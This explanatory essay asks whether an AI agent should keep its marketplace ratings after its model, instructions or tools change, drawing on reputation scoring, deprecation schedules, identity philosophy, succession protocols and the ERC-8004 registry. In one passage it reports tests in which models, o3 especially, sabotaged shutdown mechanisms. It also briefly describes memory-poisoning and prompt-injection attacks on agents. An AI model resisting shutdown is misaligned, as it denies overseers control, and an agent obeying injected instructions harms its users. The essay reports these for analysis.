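# Whether an AI agent should keep its reputation after its model, instructions or tools change

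## What has to be decided when an AI agent is updated

An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a large language model, that plans and carries out tasks. It reads files, operates other software and works through several steps without a person approving each one. Businesses can hire such agents from strangers, so they need a way to tell whether a stranger will do the job. Online marketplaces have mostly solved this problem with reputation. They attach ratings to a lasting name, and customers read the ratings before choosing. This works fairly well with human sellers, partly because the same person usually stays behind the name. But an agent's operator, the person or organisation that runs it, can replace nearly everything behind the name in an afternoon.

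Suppose a marketplace sells a bookkeeping agent that sorts receipts, posts entries to a ledger and reconciles the ledger with the bank statement. Customers have rated 200 of its jobs, 196 good and 4 bad. The operator now replaces the agent's language model with a newer one but keeps its instructions, its memory of past clients and its agent ID, the lasting identifier (here a registered name) to which the marketplace attaches the ratings. The listing looks the same as before. A new customer sees 196 good ratings out of 200 and has to decide whether to hand over a year of accounts. How well do ratings from before the change predict the work the agent will do for her now?

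She is the relying party, the person who must decide whether to trust the agent with a task. The marketplace must also decide whether to keep showing the whole track record (the stored outcomes and ratings of past jobs), drop it, or count part of it.

### The parts of an agent, and who can change them

"The operator updated the agent" can mean many things. Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026), in *Dissociative Identity*, a paper which argues that agents cannot support reputation at all, adopt a breakdown of an agent into six parts, each of which someone can replace while leaving the others alone. For the bookkeeping agent the parts look roughly like this:

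| Part | In the bookkeeping agent | Who can change it | Would a customer notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights (the learned numbers that make up the language model) | The model that reads an invoice and picks an account for it | The company that provides the model; the operator, by choosing another model | Only from the work |
| Connecting code | The program that feeds files to the model and retries failed steps | The operator | Only from the work |
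| Memory | Notes on each client's accounts and past corrections | The operator; the agent as it works; customers and attackers, through what they send it | Perhaps, if the agent forgets something it used to know |
| Instructions | Standing rules, such as asking before it posts an unusually large entry | The operator | Not unless the operator publishes them |
| Tools | Access to the accounting package, the bank feed and email | The operator; the firms that make the tools | Sometimes, since new access may need the customer's consent |
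| Runtime context | The receipts and messages of the current job | The customer, and anyone whose document ends up in the pile | She knows what she sent, and little about the rest |

The last column shows that customers would learn of many of these changes only from the quality of the work, which is a problem because bookkeeping errors can take months to surface.

The six parts together make up the agent's configuration, which is everything that produces its behaviour at a given time. The memory, the standing instructions and any description of the persona the agent should adopt sit outside the model. They form the agent's external state and can survive a change of model. The operator in the example has made a configuration swap, which means that something new runs behind the agent ID while the ID keeps its reputation. This swap is fairly mild because the operator changed only one of the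 six parts.

An agent can't be identified by its model weights alone. Hu and colleagues point to a 2025 index of agents in which most products run on three families of models, GPT, Claude and Gemini, so many agents sold as different products have the same model underneath. They also cite work in which telling a model to adopt a persona raised the toxicity of its output up to sixfold with no change to the weights, and an attack on agent memory, MINJA, that planted false memories with 98.2% success through ordinary queries alone. These are extreme results, the second from a deliberate attack, and neither has much to do with bookkeeping, but they show that an agent with the same model is not necessarily the same bookkeeper. The agent in the example has instead changed its weights and kept its old external state. Hu and colleagues hold that every model update by a provider produces measurably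 different behaviour. Nobody can tell from a list of the agent's parts whether that difference affects how it sorts receipts.

People also disagree about what counts as part of an agent. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) defines the agent as the model and the basic machinery around it, such as memory and connecting code, and treats tools as part of its environment. Under that definition, switching to a less reliable bank feed doesn't change the agent. The customer gets the wrong balance whether or not the feed counts as part of the agent, which is a good reason to include tools when deciding how much to rely on a track record.

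Chan and colleagues also distinguish an agent from its instances. An instance is the agent as set up for one particular user, with its own history, memory and tools, and instances of the same agent can behave differently. The 200 ratings in the example probably come from dozens of instances, each working on a different client's books. Even before the update, the marketplace was pooling their ratings on the reasonable guess that the instances were similar enough. After the update, it has to make that guess again with less evidence.

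### The two jobs of a reputation system

Whether the guess matters depends on what the ratings are for. One use is to predict quality, since a buyer cannot see how good a seller is but can estimate it from a record of past jobs. The other is to punish bad work, which gives a seller who could cut corners a reason not to if bad ratings will lose her future business. Hu and colleagues describe a reputation mechanism as both an informational device and a sanctioning institution, and give the example of Uber, where a driver whose rating falls below a threshold can lose access to the platform.

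The punishment can be substantial even when no platform imposes it. In *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, Cabral and Hortaçsu (2005) tracked eBay sellers over time and found that a seller's weekly sales growth fell from 7% to below zero after the first negative feedback. Presumably most of the buyers who went elsewhere had just lowered their opinion of the seller, without meaning to punish anyone. But a seller who expects to lose sales over a complaint still has a reason to avoid complaints.

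A human sole trader's ratings predict that person's conduct, and the same person loses income when the ratings fall. An AI agent's ratings predict the output of a particular configuration of model, instructions and tools, but the operator collects the fees and so bears the loss. If the operator of the bookkeeping agent replaces its model, the ratings become weaker evidence of how well the agent will do its next job, though it is hard to say how much weaker. The operator still faces about the same threat of lost business, provided that it still needs the agent's name to attract customers.

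The operator also contributed to the 196 good jobs by choosing the old model, writing the instructions and correcting the early mistakes. The same operator chose the new model, so the ratings are partly evidence of the operator's judgement, which the update doesn't change. The ratings alone do not show how much of the 98% came from the operator and how much from the model.

### The Beta score and what it assumes

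Marketplaces usually boil a track record down to a number. A standard way of doing so comes from Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*:

score = (good + 1) / (all + 2)

Suppose that the agent has a fixed but unknown probability *p* of doing a job well, and that every value of *p* between 0 and 1 is equally likely before any ratings come in. Each rating then shifts belief towards the values of *p* that fit it, by Bayes' rule. After *g* good and *b* bad jobs, this gives a beta distribution with parameters *g* + 1 and *b* + 1. Its mean, (*g* + 1) / (*g* + *b* + 2), is both the score and the probability that the next job goes well. The extra 1 and 2 have the same effect as adding one imaginary good job and one imaginary bad job, so a newcomer with no ratings starts at 0.5, and an agent with a single good job gets 0.67 rather than 1.

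The bookkeeping agent's score is 197/202, or about 0.975. With 200 ratings, the imaginary jobs hardly change the score, and the estimate is fairly tight, with 95% of the distribution between roughly 0.95 and 0.99.

All of this assumes that *p* does not change. *An analysis of the exponential decay principle in probabilistic trust models*, by ElSalamouny, Krukow and Sassone, explains that the trust model represents the rated party by one fixed probability distribution over outcomes, "invariantly in time". It reports that many researchers regard this as a serious limitation, and gives the example of an agent that switches between a normal mode and a do-not-disturb mode. Changing an agent's underlying AI model is a more drastic case. The range from 0.95 to 0.99 accounts for chance variation in 200 jobs by the old configuration, but not for the possibility that the new one has a different *p*.

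Suppose the new model botches half its jobs. After ten jobs with five failures, the agent has 201 good ratings out of 210, and its score is 202/212, or about 0.953. A customer who looks only at the score sees a slight dip. The score doesn't fall to 0.90 until the new model has done 38 jobs and failed 19 of them. The long record that made the score reliable before the update makes it slow to react afterwards. The score can also be too low, because if the new model never fails, the old model's four bad jobs still count against it.

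Because a rated party may change its behaviour, Jøsang and Ismail add an optional factor that gives older ratings less weight. This factor depends on the order in which ratings arrived, but an update can fall anywhere in that order.

### How often the model changes

Operators replace models too often for a marketplace to settle each case by hand. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into its Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led that index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024 and was the first of 17 models to lead the index from then through June 2026. Their median time at the top was about seven weeks.

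Epoch AI counts any increase in the estimated score as a change of leader, even when the gap is within the margin of error, and says that several leads would last moderately longer under a stricter test. Operators also do not have to switch whenever the lead changes. A bookkeeping agent that works well on last year's model can stay on it for a while, so the rate of lead changes is better evidence of how often operators have a reason to switch than of how often they do. An agent that completes one rated job a day needs about 29 weeks to collect 200 ratings, and at the median pace the lead would change four times in that period.

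An operator also can't keep the same model indefinitely, because providers withdraw old ones. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company notified developers on 30 September 2026 that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5, and did so on 30 November, fourteen months after the model's release. Requests to a retired model fail, so if the bookkeeping agent had been running on Sonnet 4.5, its operator would have had two months to switch models before the agent stopped working. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, that company promises at least six months for generally available models, barring safety or compliance concerns, and has set 11 December 2026 as the shutdown date for the original August 2025 version of GPT-5.

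Sometimes the builder of a named assistant has less say over a change of model. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, GPT-5.1 was removed from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, about four months after its release. The removal applied to normal chats and to GPTs, the custom assistants that users build and name. A GPT that had been running on GPT-5.1 could keep its name and instructions but needed a different model.

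Both companies advise developers to test replacement models on their own applications before the old model is retired, which implies that a recommended replacement may behave differently on a given task. The companies email retirement notices to the developers who use the model, but not to the customers of a bookkeeping agent built on it. Although the retirement schedules are public, a customer would need to know which model the agent runs on to use them.

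### Three answers

So the marketplace will face this decision repeatedly, often on a date that a third company chooses, and it needs a policy. There are three broad positions on what that policy should be.

One view is that trust should follow the ID. The operator behind it chose both the old model and the new one, and will lose the same business if the new one fails. Part of the case comes from Chan and colleagues, who argue that people will deal more readily with an agent tied to a legal person because they can pursue that person if things go wrong. On this view, the bookkeeping agent keeps its 200 ratings, much as a firm keeps its reputation when it changes staff.

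Another view is that trust should follow measured behaviour. The customer wants her receipts in the right accounts. To find out whether the updated agent will put them there, she can compare its behaviour profile with the one from before the update. A behaviour profile is a measured description of what an agent does on a fixed set of tests or in logged use. The more closely the two profiles match, the more the old ratings count.

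Hu and colleagues would focus on controls that constrain and monitor an agent while it works, rather than tie trust to its name or configuration. A name can stay the same while the configuration behind it changes, and an agent that behaves well under observation may behave differently elsewhere. For the bookkeeping agent, the controls might include software that blocks outgoing payments and holds large entries until a person has approved them, whether the agent has 196 good ratings or none.

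## Say what would make it the same agent

The comparison with a firm that changes its staff works only if the updated bookkeeping agent is still the same agent, and "the same" has two meanings. Two copies of today's newspaper are the same because they are alike, which philosophers call qualitative identity. The copy on the kitchen table is the same as the one that came through the door this morning because it is one object, even if someone has since spilled coffee on it, and philosophers call this numerical identity. An agent with a new model may still be the same agent in this second sense, even if it no longer behaves much like it did before. A competitor's agent, built from the same model and similar instructions, may behave almost exactly like the bookkeeper and still be a different agent.

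### The ship of Theseus

Plutarch writes in *Life of Theseus* that the Athenians preserved Theseus's thirty-oared galley until the late fourth century BC, replacing old timbers with sound ones from time to time. Philosophers disagreed about whether it remained the same ship.

Hobbes made the puzzle harder in *Elements of Philosophy* (1655) by supposing that someone had kept the old planks and put them back together in the same order. If a ship stays the same because its form survives a change of matter, the repaired ship is the ship of Theseus. But the reassembled ship has the same form and the original planks, so there is at least as much reason to call it the ship of Theseus. There would then be "two ships numerically the same, which is absurd."

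Hobbes also rejected two other tests of sameness. If sameness required the same matter, the man who sins and the man who is punished would be different men, because bodies change constantly. If it required all the same properties, a man who sat down would become a different man. Hobbes concluded that the answer depends on what we call the thing when we ask whether it is the same. Socrates in old age is the same man as the infant Socrates but not the same body. A city stays the same city as long as its acts come from the same institution, even if all the citizens are new. Hobbes thought a ship is matter in a certain shape, so a ship with half its planks replaced is partly the same ship and partly not.

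Derek Parfit drew a more radical conclusion about people in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). One of his arguments, which course notes from Pomona College summarise, considers a range of cases in which a person changes by greater and greater amounts. The result is clearly the same person at one end and clearly not at the other, but for some cases in between, "yes" and "no" are equally appropriate answers to whether it is the same person. The writer of the notes found this intolerable but could not see how to resist it.

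In Parfit's other argument, surgeons transplant each half of a woman's brain into a different body, and two people wake up with her memories and character. She can't be both of them, since they are two people, and there is no reason to pick one. Yet her relation to each seems to contain everything that would have mattered to her if only one had woken. Parfit concluded that what matters is psychological connection, such as memory, intention and character, rather than identity. This connection comes in degrees and can hold between one person and two successors.

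Parfit was asking what people should care about in their own survival. A customer choosing a bookkeeper has a different concern, but she can reason the same way. To judge how well old ratings predict new work, she needs to know how much of what produced the old work is still there, and she may never need to decide whether it is the same bookkeeper.

### Five answers

People who run a registry usually want a yes or no answer on whether a changed agent is still the same agent. The answer could depend on the agent's weights, its persona, its assembled system, its owner, or its memory combined with an authorised succession.

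Few people defend the weights as a full theory of what an agent is, though some policies rely on them. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its models, partly because some models act to avoid shutdown. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) object in *How to Count AIs* that this can work only if the preserved weights share the goals of whatever was resisting shutdown, which might instead be a single conversation or a group of cooperating copies. A registry might still want to use weights, because much of the bookkeeper's ability to read an invoice and choose an account for it comes from them, and because they are a file, so the registry can check whether two sets match. But the bookkeeper would then be the same agent as every other product built on its model, perhaps including a companion chatbot.

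Users of companion apps often treat the persona as the agent. In February 2023 the company behind the companion chatbot Replika removed erotic role play from the app after an order from Italy's data protection authority. De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, analysed 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit and found that negative posts rose from about 23 a day before the change to about 141 after it. Positive posts also rose, from 24 to 60, though many of these were jokes and fond memories of the old companion. Two of the researchers read 100 posts that software had classified as sad and found that 40 linked the sadness to the loss of the companion itself. Reddit users who post about Replika are not typical customers, but some of them reacted to a change in how their companions responded as though the company had taken the companions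 away.

The best case for the persona is that people judge one another similarly. De Freitas and colleagues cite experiments in which changes to someone's morality or personality disrupted judgements of identity more than changes to memories or desires did. But a persona is poor evidence of how well an agent does bookkeeping, because a new model can keep the old tone of voice and still sort receipts worse.

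Another option is to count the whole assembled system as the agent. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (Zhao and Zhao, 2026) describes a common shorthand that identifies an agent with a model plus a harness, meaning the connecting code. Arbel and colleagues look more broadly for whatever pursues a coherent set of goals, which they suggest may include shared memory, context and a swarm of subagents. The argument for counting every part is that the old ratings came from the whole system, and changing any part might change the results. Taken strictly, though, this runs into Hobbes's point about the man who sits down. The bookkeeper adds to its memory with every receipt, so it would be a new agent after every job. A looser version needs a threshold for how much change an agent can survive, and Arbel and colleagues concede that appealing to psychological continuity doesn't provide one.

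The responsible owner, in this case the operator, is the easiest thing to hold constant. Arbel and colleagues call tying each AI action to a human principal "thin identity", and they want the law to put agents inside a new kind of company with identifiable owners. An owner can pay compensation, and a company survives the replacement of everyone in it, like Hobbes's city. Because agents make many decisions that no human reviews, Arbel and colleagues don't think the owner is enough. They also want "thick identity", which means identifying the AI actors themselves by their goals.

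Asking the agent which of these it is doesn't help much, because a language model will describe itself differently depending on how the question is worded. Wording can also affect how a model behaves. Arbel and colleagues report tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. It resisted less when told to allow "the machine", rather than "yourself", to be shut down, but the other models tested did not show this effect. Telling models that the computer held their only copy, and that they would never run again, increased resistance in every model that already resisted. Arbel and colleagues infer that some models extend self-interested concern to their copies. That may be right, but the warning could also have an effect because it makes the scene more dramatic. In either case, an operator who can change how an agent acts by changing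 what it believes itself to be can also write "you are the same agent as before" into its instructions, so a registry should give very little weight to what the agent says about itself.

### Memory and authorised succession

The remaining answer is the one that Zhao and Zhao defend, and theirs is the most worked-out proposal of the five. They split a running agent into a part that must stay continuous and a part that anyone with the right authority may replace. The continuous part has three components:

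- *I*, the identity record, which holds the agent's designation, relationships and values;
- *M*, its private memory, including unfinished work;
- *B*, its "body", meaning the code, prompts, tools, policies and tests that the agent runs with.

The replaceable part contains the model, the harness, the host computer, and the chat accounts and other channels people use to reach the agent. So the bookkeeper can swap its language model, move to another server and start answering on Telegram without becoming a new agent.

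Continuity does not require the three components to stay frozen. If *v* stands for a recorded version, moving an agent from time *t* to time *t* + 1 with no other change must satisfy

*v_I*(*t* + 1) = *v_I*(*t*)

*v_M*(*t*) ≤ *v_M*(*t* + 1)

*v_B*(*t* + 1) = *v_B*(*t*)

The identity record and the body stay at the same version. The ≤ sign means the new memory must be an auditable continuation of the old one, so the agent may learn during the move but may not quietly lose its history. The operator can also edit the body or the identity record, as long as someone with authority approves the edit as a separate step. The lineage then continues with a new version number.

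To move the agent, the operator first stops the old one from taking new work and "fences" it, which means raising an authority number so that participating software rejects anything the old agent tries to do afterwards. The operator then saves a checkpoint of the agent's state, checks it for damage, connects the new model and accounts, and loads the state into the new installation. The new installation takes over the authority and resumes the unfinished jobs only after the continuity checks pass.

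Zhao and Zhao give trusted custodians, the people who control the deployment, the power to approve an agent's successor. The agent can help with the checkpoint and the health checks, but it cannot promote its own successor unless a custodian deliberately delegates that power. A name or serial number can't establish which copy is the successor, because anyone who copies the agent's folder to a second server also copies its serial number.

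They tested the design with an open-source implementation called Enoch. One established agent moved from a laptop to a desktop and back. It then switched from OpenAI's Codex to Anthropic's Claude Code, which changed both the model and the harness, and later moved from Slack to Telegram. Its identity record, memory, body version and 22 old task numbers survived. In a separate supervised study, agents added up three ledger entries under Codex, moved to a system called Muse to multiply the subtotal, and returned to Codex. All five ordinary round trips succeeded at the first attempt, as did five comparison runs that did not switch systems. In a further run, the researchers killed the Muse process before it had replied. The task resumed from its checkpoint, and the software rejected a reply that carried the killed process's code.

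These tests were small. They used toy arithmetic, a human operator passed the messages, and Zhao and Zhao ran the checking program themselves. The tests show that the handover can work mechanically, which is all Zhao and Zhao claim. They say they use the word identity "functionally, without claims of consciousness, personhood or metaphysical persistence." They leave behaviour to separate benchmarks, because an authorised successor may behave differently from its predecessor, and an unauthorised copy may answer every question about its identity correctly.

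That separation limits what the design can offer the marketplace, because a properly authorised handover keeps the bookkeeper the same agent even if its new model botches half its jobs. Over several years, the operator could replace every prompt, tool and line of code in approved steps, and the resulting agent would have an unbroken lineage to the original without resembling it. A customer couldn't tell from the name how much had changed, but could at least check the record of those steps.

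### Four cases

The five answers give different results when applied to things operators actually do. In the table, "yes" means that the agent still counts as the same agent afterwards.

| What makes it the same | Operator replaces the model, keeps the memory | Operator rewrites the instructions | Operator sells the agent intact | Operator copies it and runs both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | No | Yes | Yes | Both match |
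| Persona | Yes, if the new model keeps the character | Only if the character survives | Yes, until the buyer changes it | Both match |
| Assembled system | No, on a strict reading | No, on a strict reading | Yes | Both match at first |
| Responsible owner | Yes | Yes | No, unless the buyer takes over the company that owns it | Both have the same owner |
| Memory and authorised succession | Yes, with authority | Yes, as an approved new version | Yes, if authority passes to the buyer | One sole successor at most |

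The answers disagree about whether an agent stays the same after a change of model, the case the marketplace will meet most often. The yeses in that column also rest on different reasons. Under the owner answer, it is the same agent because the same business still has something to lose. Under the succession answer, it is the same agent because the client notes and unfinished jobs carried over through an approved handover. Neither reason has much to do with whether the new model can tell a repair from an improvement, which is an important distinction in bookkeeping.

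The weights answer also gives odd results when instructions change. If the operator deletes the rule that the agent must ask before posting an unusually large entry, the agent still counts as the same one, though a customer might care about that edit more than about a new model.

By contrast, a sale can leave the agent's weights, persona, memory and instructions unchanged, so its work the next day should be about as good as before. But the person who corrected its early mistakes has gone, and the buyer may have different plans for it, so a customer would want to know about the sale even if she decided to ignore it. Arbel and colleagues propose that changes in the ownership of their agent companies take effect only when they are publicly recorded.

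### Why two copies can't each inherit the record

Copying is a bigger problem for these answers than the other cases. Suppose the operator duplicates the bookkeeping agent, including its memory, and lists both copies on the marketplace with the original's 200 ratings. If copies A and B are each numerically the same agent as the original, they must be the same agent as each other. They aren't, since A can be working on a bakery's accounts while B is switched off, so at most one of them can be the original. The weights, persona and system answers give no reason to choose one copy over the other. Hobbes faced the same problem with two ships of the same form.

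A marketplace might shrug at the logic and let both copies keep the record anyway. Suppose each then does 20 jobs, and A does all of them well while B botches ten. The Beta score gives

A: (196 + 20 + 1) / (220 + 2) = 217/222, or about 0.977

B: (196 + 10 + 1) / (220 + 2) = 207/222, or about 0.932

As long as A and B have the same configuration and get similar work, B's ten failures are as much evidence about A as about B. Pooling all 240 jobs gives 227/242, or about 0.938, for both. But a customer looking at A's page sees 0.977 and doesn't see that B has failed half its jobs. The operator can then withdraw B and keep running A without B's failures ever appearing on A's record.

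Separate records also make the copies look independent. A customer might hire A to do her books and B to check them. If each goes wrong on one job in 40 and their errors are unrelated, both will go wrong on the same job about once in 1,600. But two copies of one configuration may well misread the same faded receipt in the same way, and if their errors always coincide, B will catch none of A's errors.

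The old ratings are still good evidence about both copies, because the same evidence can apply to any number of similar agents. This is close to Parfit's point that one person can be connected to two successors but can't be identical to both. The problem is that each copy gets a separate record containing the same 200 jobs, as though each had done them.

One solution, from Zhao and Zhao, is to let one copy continue as the sole authorised successor and treat the other as a replica or as a descendant with its own identity. This settles which copy keeps the record, although the other may be just as good at bookkeeping. It also depends on cooperation, because their guarantee doesn't cover a rogue copy with its own working credentials unless outside services reject it.

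The alternative is a single record that every copy adds to, so that B's failures appear on A's page. This follows naturally from the owner answer, under which the record belongs to the operator and no copy inherits anything. A shared record is accurate while the copies remain alike, but A and B will form different memories from different clients, and after a few months the pooled score may be an average that describes neither bookkeeper.

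### Sameness for a purpose

Perhaps it is a mistake to look for one answer. Hobbes argued that sameness depends on whether we are asking about a man, a body or a city. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) take a similar view of personhood for AI agents. They favour a flexible approach over a single essential definition, so that society can confer a bundle of obligations where accountability requires it. For an updated agent, this would mean asking why we need to know whether it is the same, and allowing different answers for blame, prediction, contracts and personal relationships where necessary.

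Blame mostly follows the owner. If the bookkeeper misstated a client's tax in March and the operator replaced its model in April, the client will not accept that nobody is left to blame. After a sale, the seller should still answer for mistakes made before it, so the blame cannot all follow the agent's memory. Blaming the owner alone may not be enough, though. Arbel and colleagues imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, where Anna always gets the blame for what Betty does. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will never deter Betty. They argue that penalties must reach whichever AI entities share the goals behind the harm, in addition to any liability for the owner. For a marketplace that can only withhold business from an operator, blaming the owner will usually be enough.

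Past results help predict an agent's performance only if the agent is similar to the one that produced them. Being numerically the same agent is neither necessary nor sufficient for that similarity. Suppose a different operator runs an agent with the same model, instructions and tools as the updated bookkeeper. That agent's results from last week may predict the updated bookkeeper's performance better than the bookkeeper's own results from last year. Parfit's way of thinking is most useful here because similarity comes in degrees, and a yes-or-no answer would leave out how similar the agents are.

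Contracts usually name a party, so an operator who promised to reconcile a year of accounts by 31 March still owes the work after changing the model. Finishing the work also requires the agent's memory and half-done files, so authorised succession matters for performing the duty even though the operator bears it. Copying an agent can make it impossible to tell which copy a loosely worded duty applies to. Futility Closet's *The Ship of Theseus* (2014) quotes the philosopher Roderick Chisholm on a captain who has vowed to go down with his ship. The ship has been repaired, and another has been built from its old planks. The two collide and start to sink, and the captain doesn't know which one he promised to go down with. A customer whose contract names "the agent" has a milder version of this problem if the operator copies the agent and sells one of the copies, but she can have a lawyer fix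 the wording beforehand.

Ru (2026), in *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships*, proposes that long-term users of robots and similar systems see sameness as a matter of degree. They would judge it by how the agent looks and sounds, how it usually behaves, and their shared history with it. Some of these would count more than others, depending on the relationship. These are testable conjectures, supported mostly by research on people or on short interactions with machines. In one cited study, a robot's memory of earlier interaction affected how competent people thought it was, but memory alone did not strongly persuade them that it was the same robot in a new body.

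Some experimental evidence suggests that users care about more than how well a product works. De Freitas and colleagues asked 320 users of companion apps to imagine an update. Those who imagined that their companion had turned cold scored 51 on average on a measure of mourning, compared with 8 for those who imagined no change. An option to restore the old companion lowered the average from 51 to 39 in the first group but raised it from 8 to 16 in the second, possibly because it made people suspect that their companion had changed. These were reactions to a hypothetical update, and few people will mourn a bookkeeping agent, though a client might still miss one that remembered which of her suppliers always invoices twice.

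So the four purposes lead to different answers when the bookkeeper's model changes, and the answers are fairly sensible. The operator keeps the blame and the contracts, the client still has an agent that remembers her, and nobody knows how well the old ratings predict the new model's work until somebody looks at that work.

The people who run a registry might object that they can't use a definition of sameness that varies with purpose. They have one entry per agent and thousands of updates to process, so they need a rule that software can apply. A varying definition also encourages operators to choose whichever version suits them. An operator could claim to run the same agent when advertising its 196 good ratings, and a new one when a client complains about the other four.

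That abuse is possible only if the operator picks the purpose. The registry can instead pick it in advance and keep several facts in one entry, each with a fixed rule for what it stays attached to. Many countries already treat motor vehicles roughly this way. The inspection certificate stays with the car, penalty points stay with the driver, and a sale changes the registered keeper without affecting either. The authorities can fine a speeding driver without deciding whether a new engine makes the car a different one. Similarly, an agent's entry could attach complaints to the operator, unfinished jobs to the authorised successor, and ratings to the configuration that earned them.

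The reply has a drawback, because customers like a single number. The marketplace's rating serves as both a forecast and a punishment. Once the operator can change the worker without changing the name, a marketplace that uses one number has to choose which purpose it should mainly serve, and the number will sometimes mislead customers who use it for the other purpose.

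## Check what the agent ID proves

A registry can attach complaints to the operator and ratings to the configuration only if it can tell who the operator is and which configuration is running. Often it has only the agent ID. On an ordinary marketplace, the ID is an account name, and a successful login shows only that somebody knows the password. The bookkeeping agent's operator logs in with the same password before and after replacing the model, so the login doesn't reveal the change.

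### What IDs are for

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) compares an ID for an AI system to an aircraft's tail number, which lets an inspector look up the history of one particular Boeing 747. The proposed ID contains a unique string, called the identifier, and attributes, which can be any useful information about the system, such as its test results, certificates, past incidents or the company that deploys it. Each ID is attached to an instance, roughly one user's session, because an attacker might hijack one instance without affecting the others.

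Suppose an agent malfunctions and floods online forums with spam. Each forum can cancel the access key it gave the agent, but the agent can carry on elsewhere, and no forum sees the others' complaints. If the agent shows every forum the same ID, the company that runs it can receive the complaints under that ID and shut it down. Chan and colleagues also imagine an agent that creates sub-agents to make scam phone calls. Each sub-agent's ID links to its parent's, so investigators can work back from a call record to the person who started the scam. They concede that tracing internet addresses might achieve the same thing more slowly, and that a scammer could run agents without IDs unless the phone company refused to connect them.

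An ID can do these jobs even if the operator has changed the model, because they only require someone to find the agent and the people behind it. Certificates go out of date more easily. In another of the paper's examples, a trusted third party checks an agent's history for prompt injections, which are instructions an attacker has hidden in material the agent reads, and then adds a certificate to the agent's ID. The certificate is accurate when issued, but the agent could receive a receipt with hidden instructions an hour later.

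An ID can also mislead if someone alters it on its way to the customer, forges one in another company's name, or attaches a genuine ID to a different agent. Encrypted connections protect against alteration, and digital signatures protect against forgery. To stop people from misusing a genuine ID, Chan and colleagues suggest binding it cryptographically to each output. This works against outsiders, but an operator that holds the binding key can still bind the bookkeeping agent's ID to any model's output.

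Even a genuine ID can contain wrong information. Chan and colleagues note that, as of April 2024, OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the system card, the public document that describes the model's properties and risks.

Their suggested identifier has one part for the system and one for the instance. They add in a footnote that the system part should change whenever the underlying model changes. They would give a system with retrained weights a new identifier that links to the old one. A customer who looked up the bookkeeping agent after its update would then see a new system identifier and know to ask what had happened to the old one.

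### ERC-8004, step by step

ERC-8004, a proposed standard for the Ethereum blockchain, takes the other approach and gives each agent one permanent number. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep jointly, and Ethereum also runs small programs called smart contracts, which anyone can use for a fee. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025), in *ERC-8004*, proposed contracts that would let agents from different companies look one another up without going through a marketplace. The identity and reputation contracts have run on Ethereum since January 2026, and Singh (2026), in *What is ERC-8004?*, a guide from the infrastructure company Alchemy, counts more than twenty networks with copies. QuickNode, another infrastructure company, documents the identity contract in *ERC-8004 Identity Registry* (2026).

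For the bookkeeping agent, the process would go like this:

1. **Registering.** The operator calls `register`. The contract creates a token, of the same type that people use to trade digital art, and gives it the next free number. This number is the agent's permanent ID. The token links to a registration file with the agent's name, a description and the web addresses where it takes work. Nobody checks that there is a working agent at those addresses.
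2. **Changing the file.** The owner calls `setAgentURI` to link to a new file. The old links stay in the public log. If the file sits at an ordinary web address, though, the owner can rewrite it in place and the blockchain will record nothing.
3. **Transferring ownership.** The owner sends the token to a buyer. The contract clears the agent's working wallet, which holds the key the agent signs with, so the buyer has to authorise a new one. The ratings stay with the number.
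4. **Leaving feedback.** Anyone except the owner and its authorised operators can call `giveFeedback` with the agent's number, a rating and up to two labels, or tags. They can add a link to a longer review with details such as proof of payment.
5. **Reading a summary.** A customer calls `getSummary` with the agent's number, a list of the reviewers she wants to count and any tags. The contract returns their average rating.

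Step 4 has no required field for the model, the instructions or any other part of the configuration, and step 5 has no way to request only the ratings since a given date or version. The standard has changed a good deal since the first proposal, but not in these two respects. The middle column below describes Ethereum's second published draft.

| | First draft, August 2025 | Second draft | Deployed contracts, 2026 |
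|---|---|---|---|
| Register | `New`, with a web domain and a blockchain address | `register`, which creates a transferable token | `register`, which creates a transferable token |
| Change the details | `Update` | A new link to the registration file | `setAgentURI` |
| Change the owner | No transfer function, though `Update` can replace the address | Transfer the token | Transfer the token, which clears the working wallet |
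| Leave feedback | `AcceptFeedback` logs permission, and the client keeps the rating in its own file | `giveFeedback`, from 0 to 100, with the agent's signed permission | `giveFeedback`, almost any number, with no permission |
| Read a summary | No function | `getSummary`, with an optional list of reviewers | `getSummary`, with a compulsory list of reviewers |
| Required field for the configuration | None | None | None |

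Any version numbers in the registration file belong to the services it lists. In the second draft's example, they are the versions of the communication protocols that the agent uses. A longer review can include model and version information, according to RNWY's *ERC-8004*, a guide from a company that offers an extra ID to agents registered under the standard. But the bookkeeping agent's customers don't know which model it runs on unless the operator tells them.

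Suppose the agent's 196 good ratings are entered as 100 and its 4 bad ones as 0, so its average is 98. On 1 June the operator replaces the model. This doesn't require calling any of the functions above, so the blockchain has no record of the change and the average stays at 98. On 1 July the operator sells the agent. The average is still 98, but the log records the transfer. A careful customer could find the transfer and count only later ratings, but she would have to do this herself because `getSummary` doesn't.

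QuickNode explains that the designers made the token transferable partly so that a company that buys an agent can inherit its history. This is reasonable if the buyer doesn't change the agent. But Singh advises customers to check whether an agent has changed owners before they trust its history, and warns that a model update can alter an agent's behaviour overnight.

RNWY adds a second token that can't leave the owner's wallet. If the owner sells the ERC-8004 token, the second one stays behind and reveals the sale. It wouldn't reveal that the same owner had switched the agent to a new model, and a seller could still hide a sale by giving the buyer the wallet's private key.

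### What is in the registries

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of how people use the contracts. It covers all 173,473 agents registered and all 155,300 feedback records posted on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base from launch until 13 May 2026, along with the files these linked to.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
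| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
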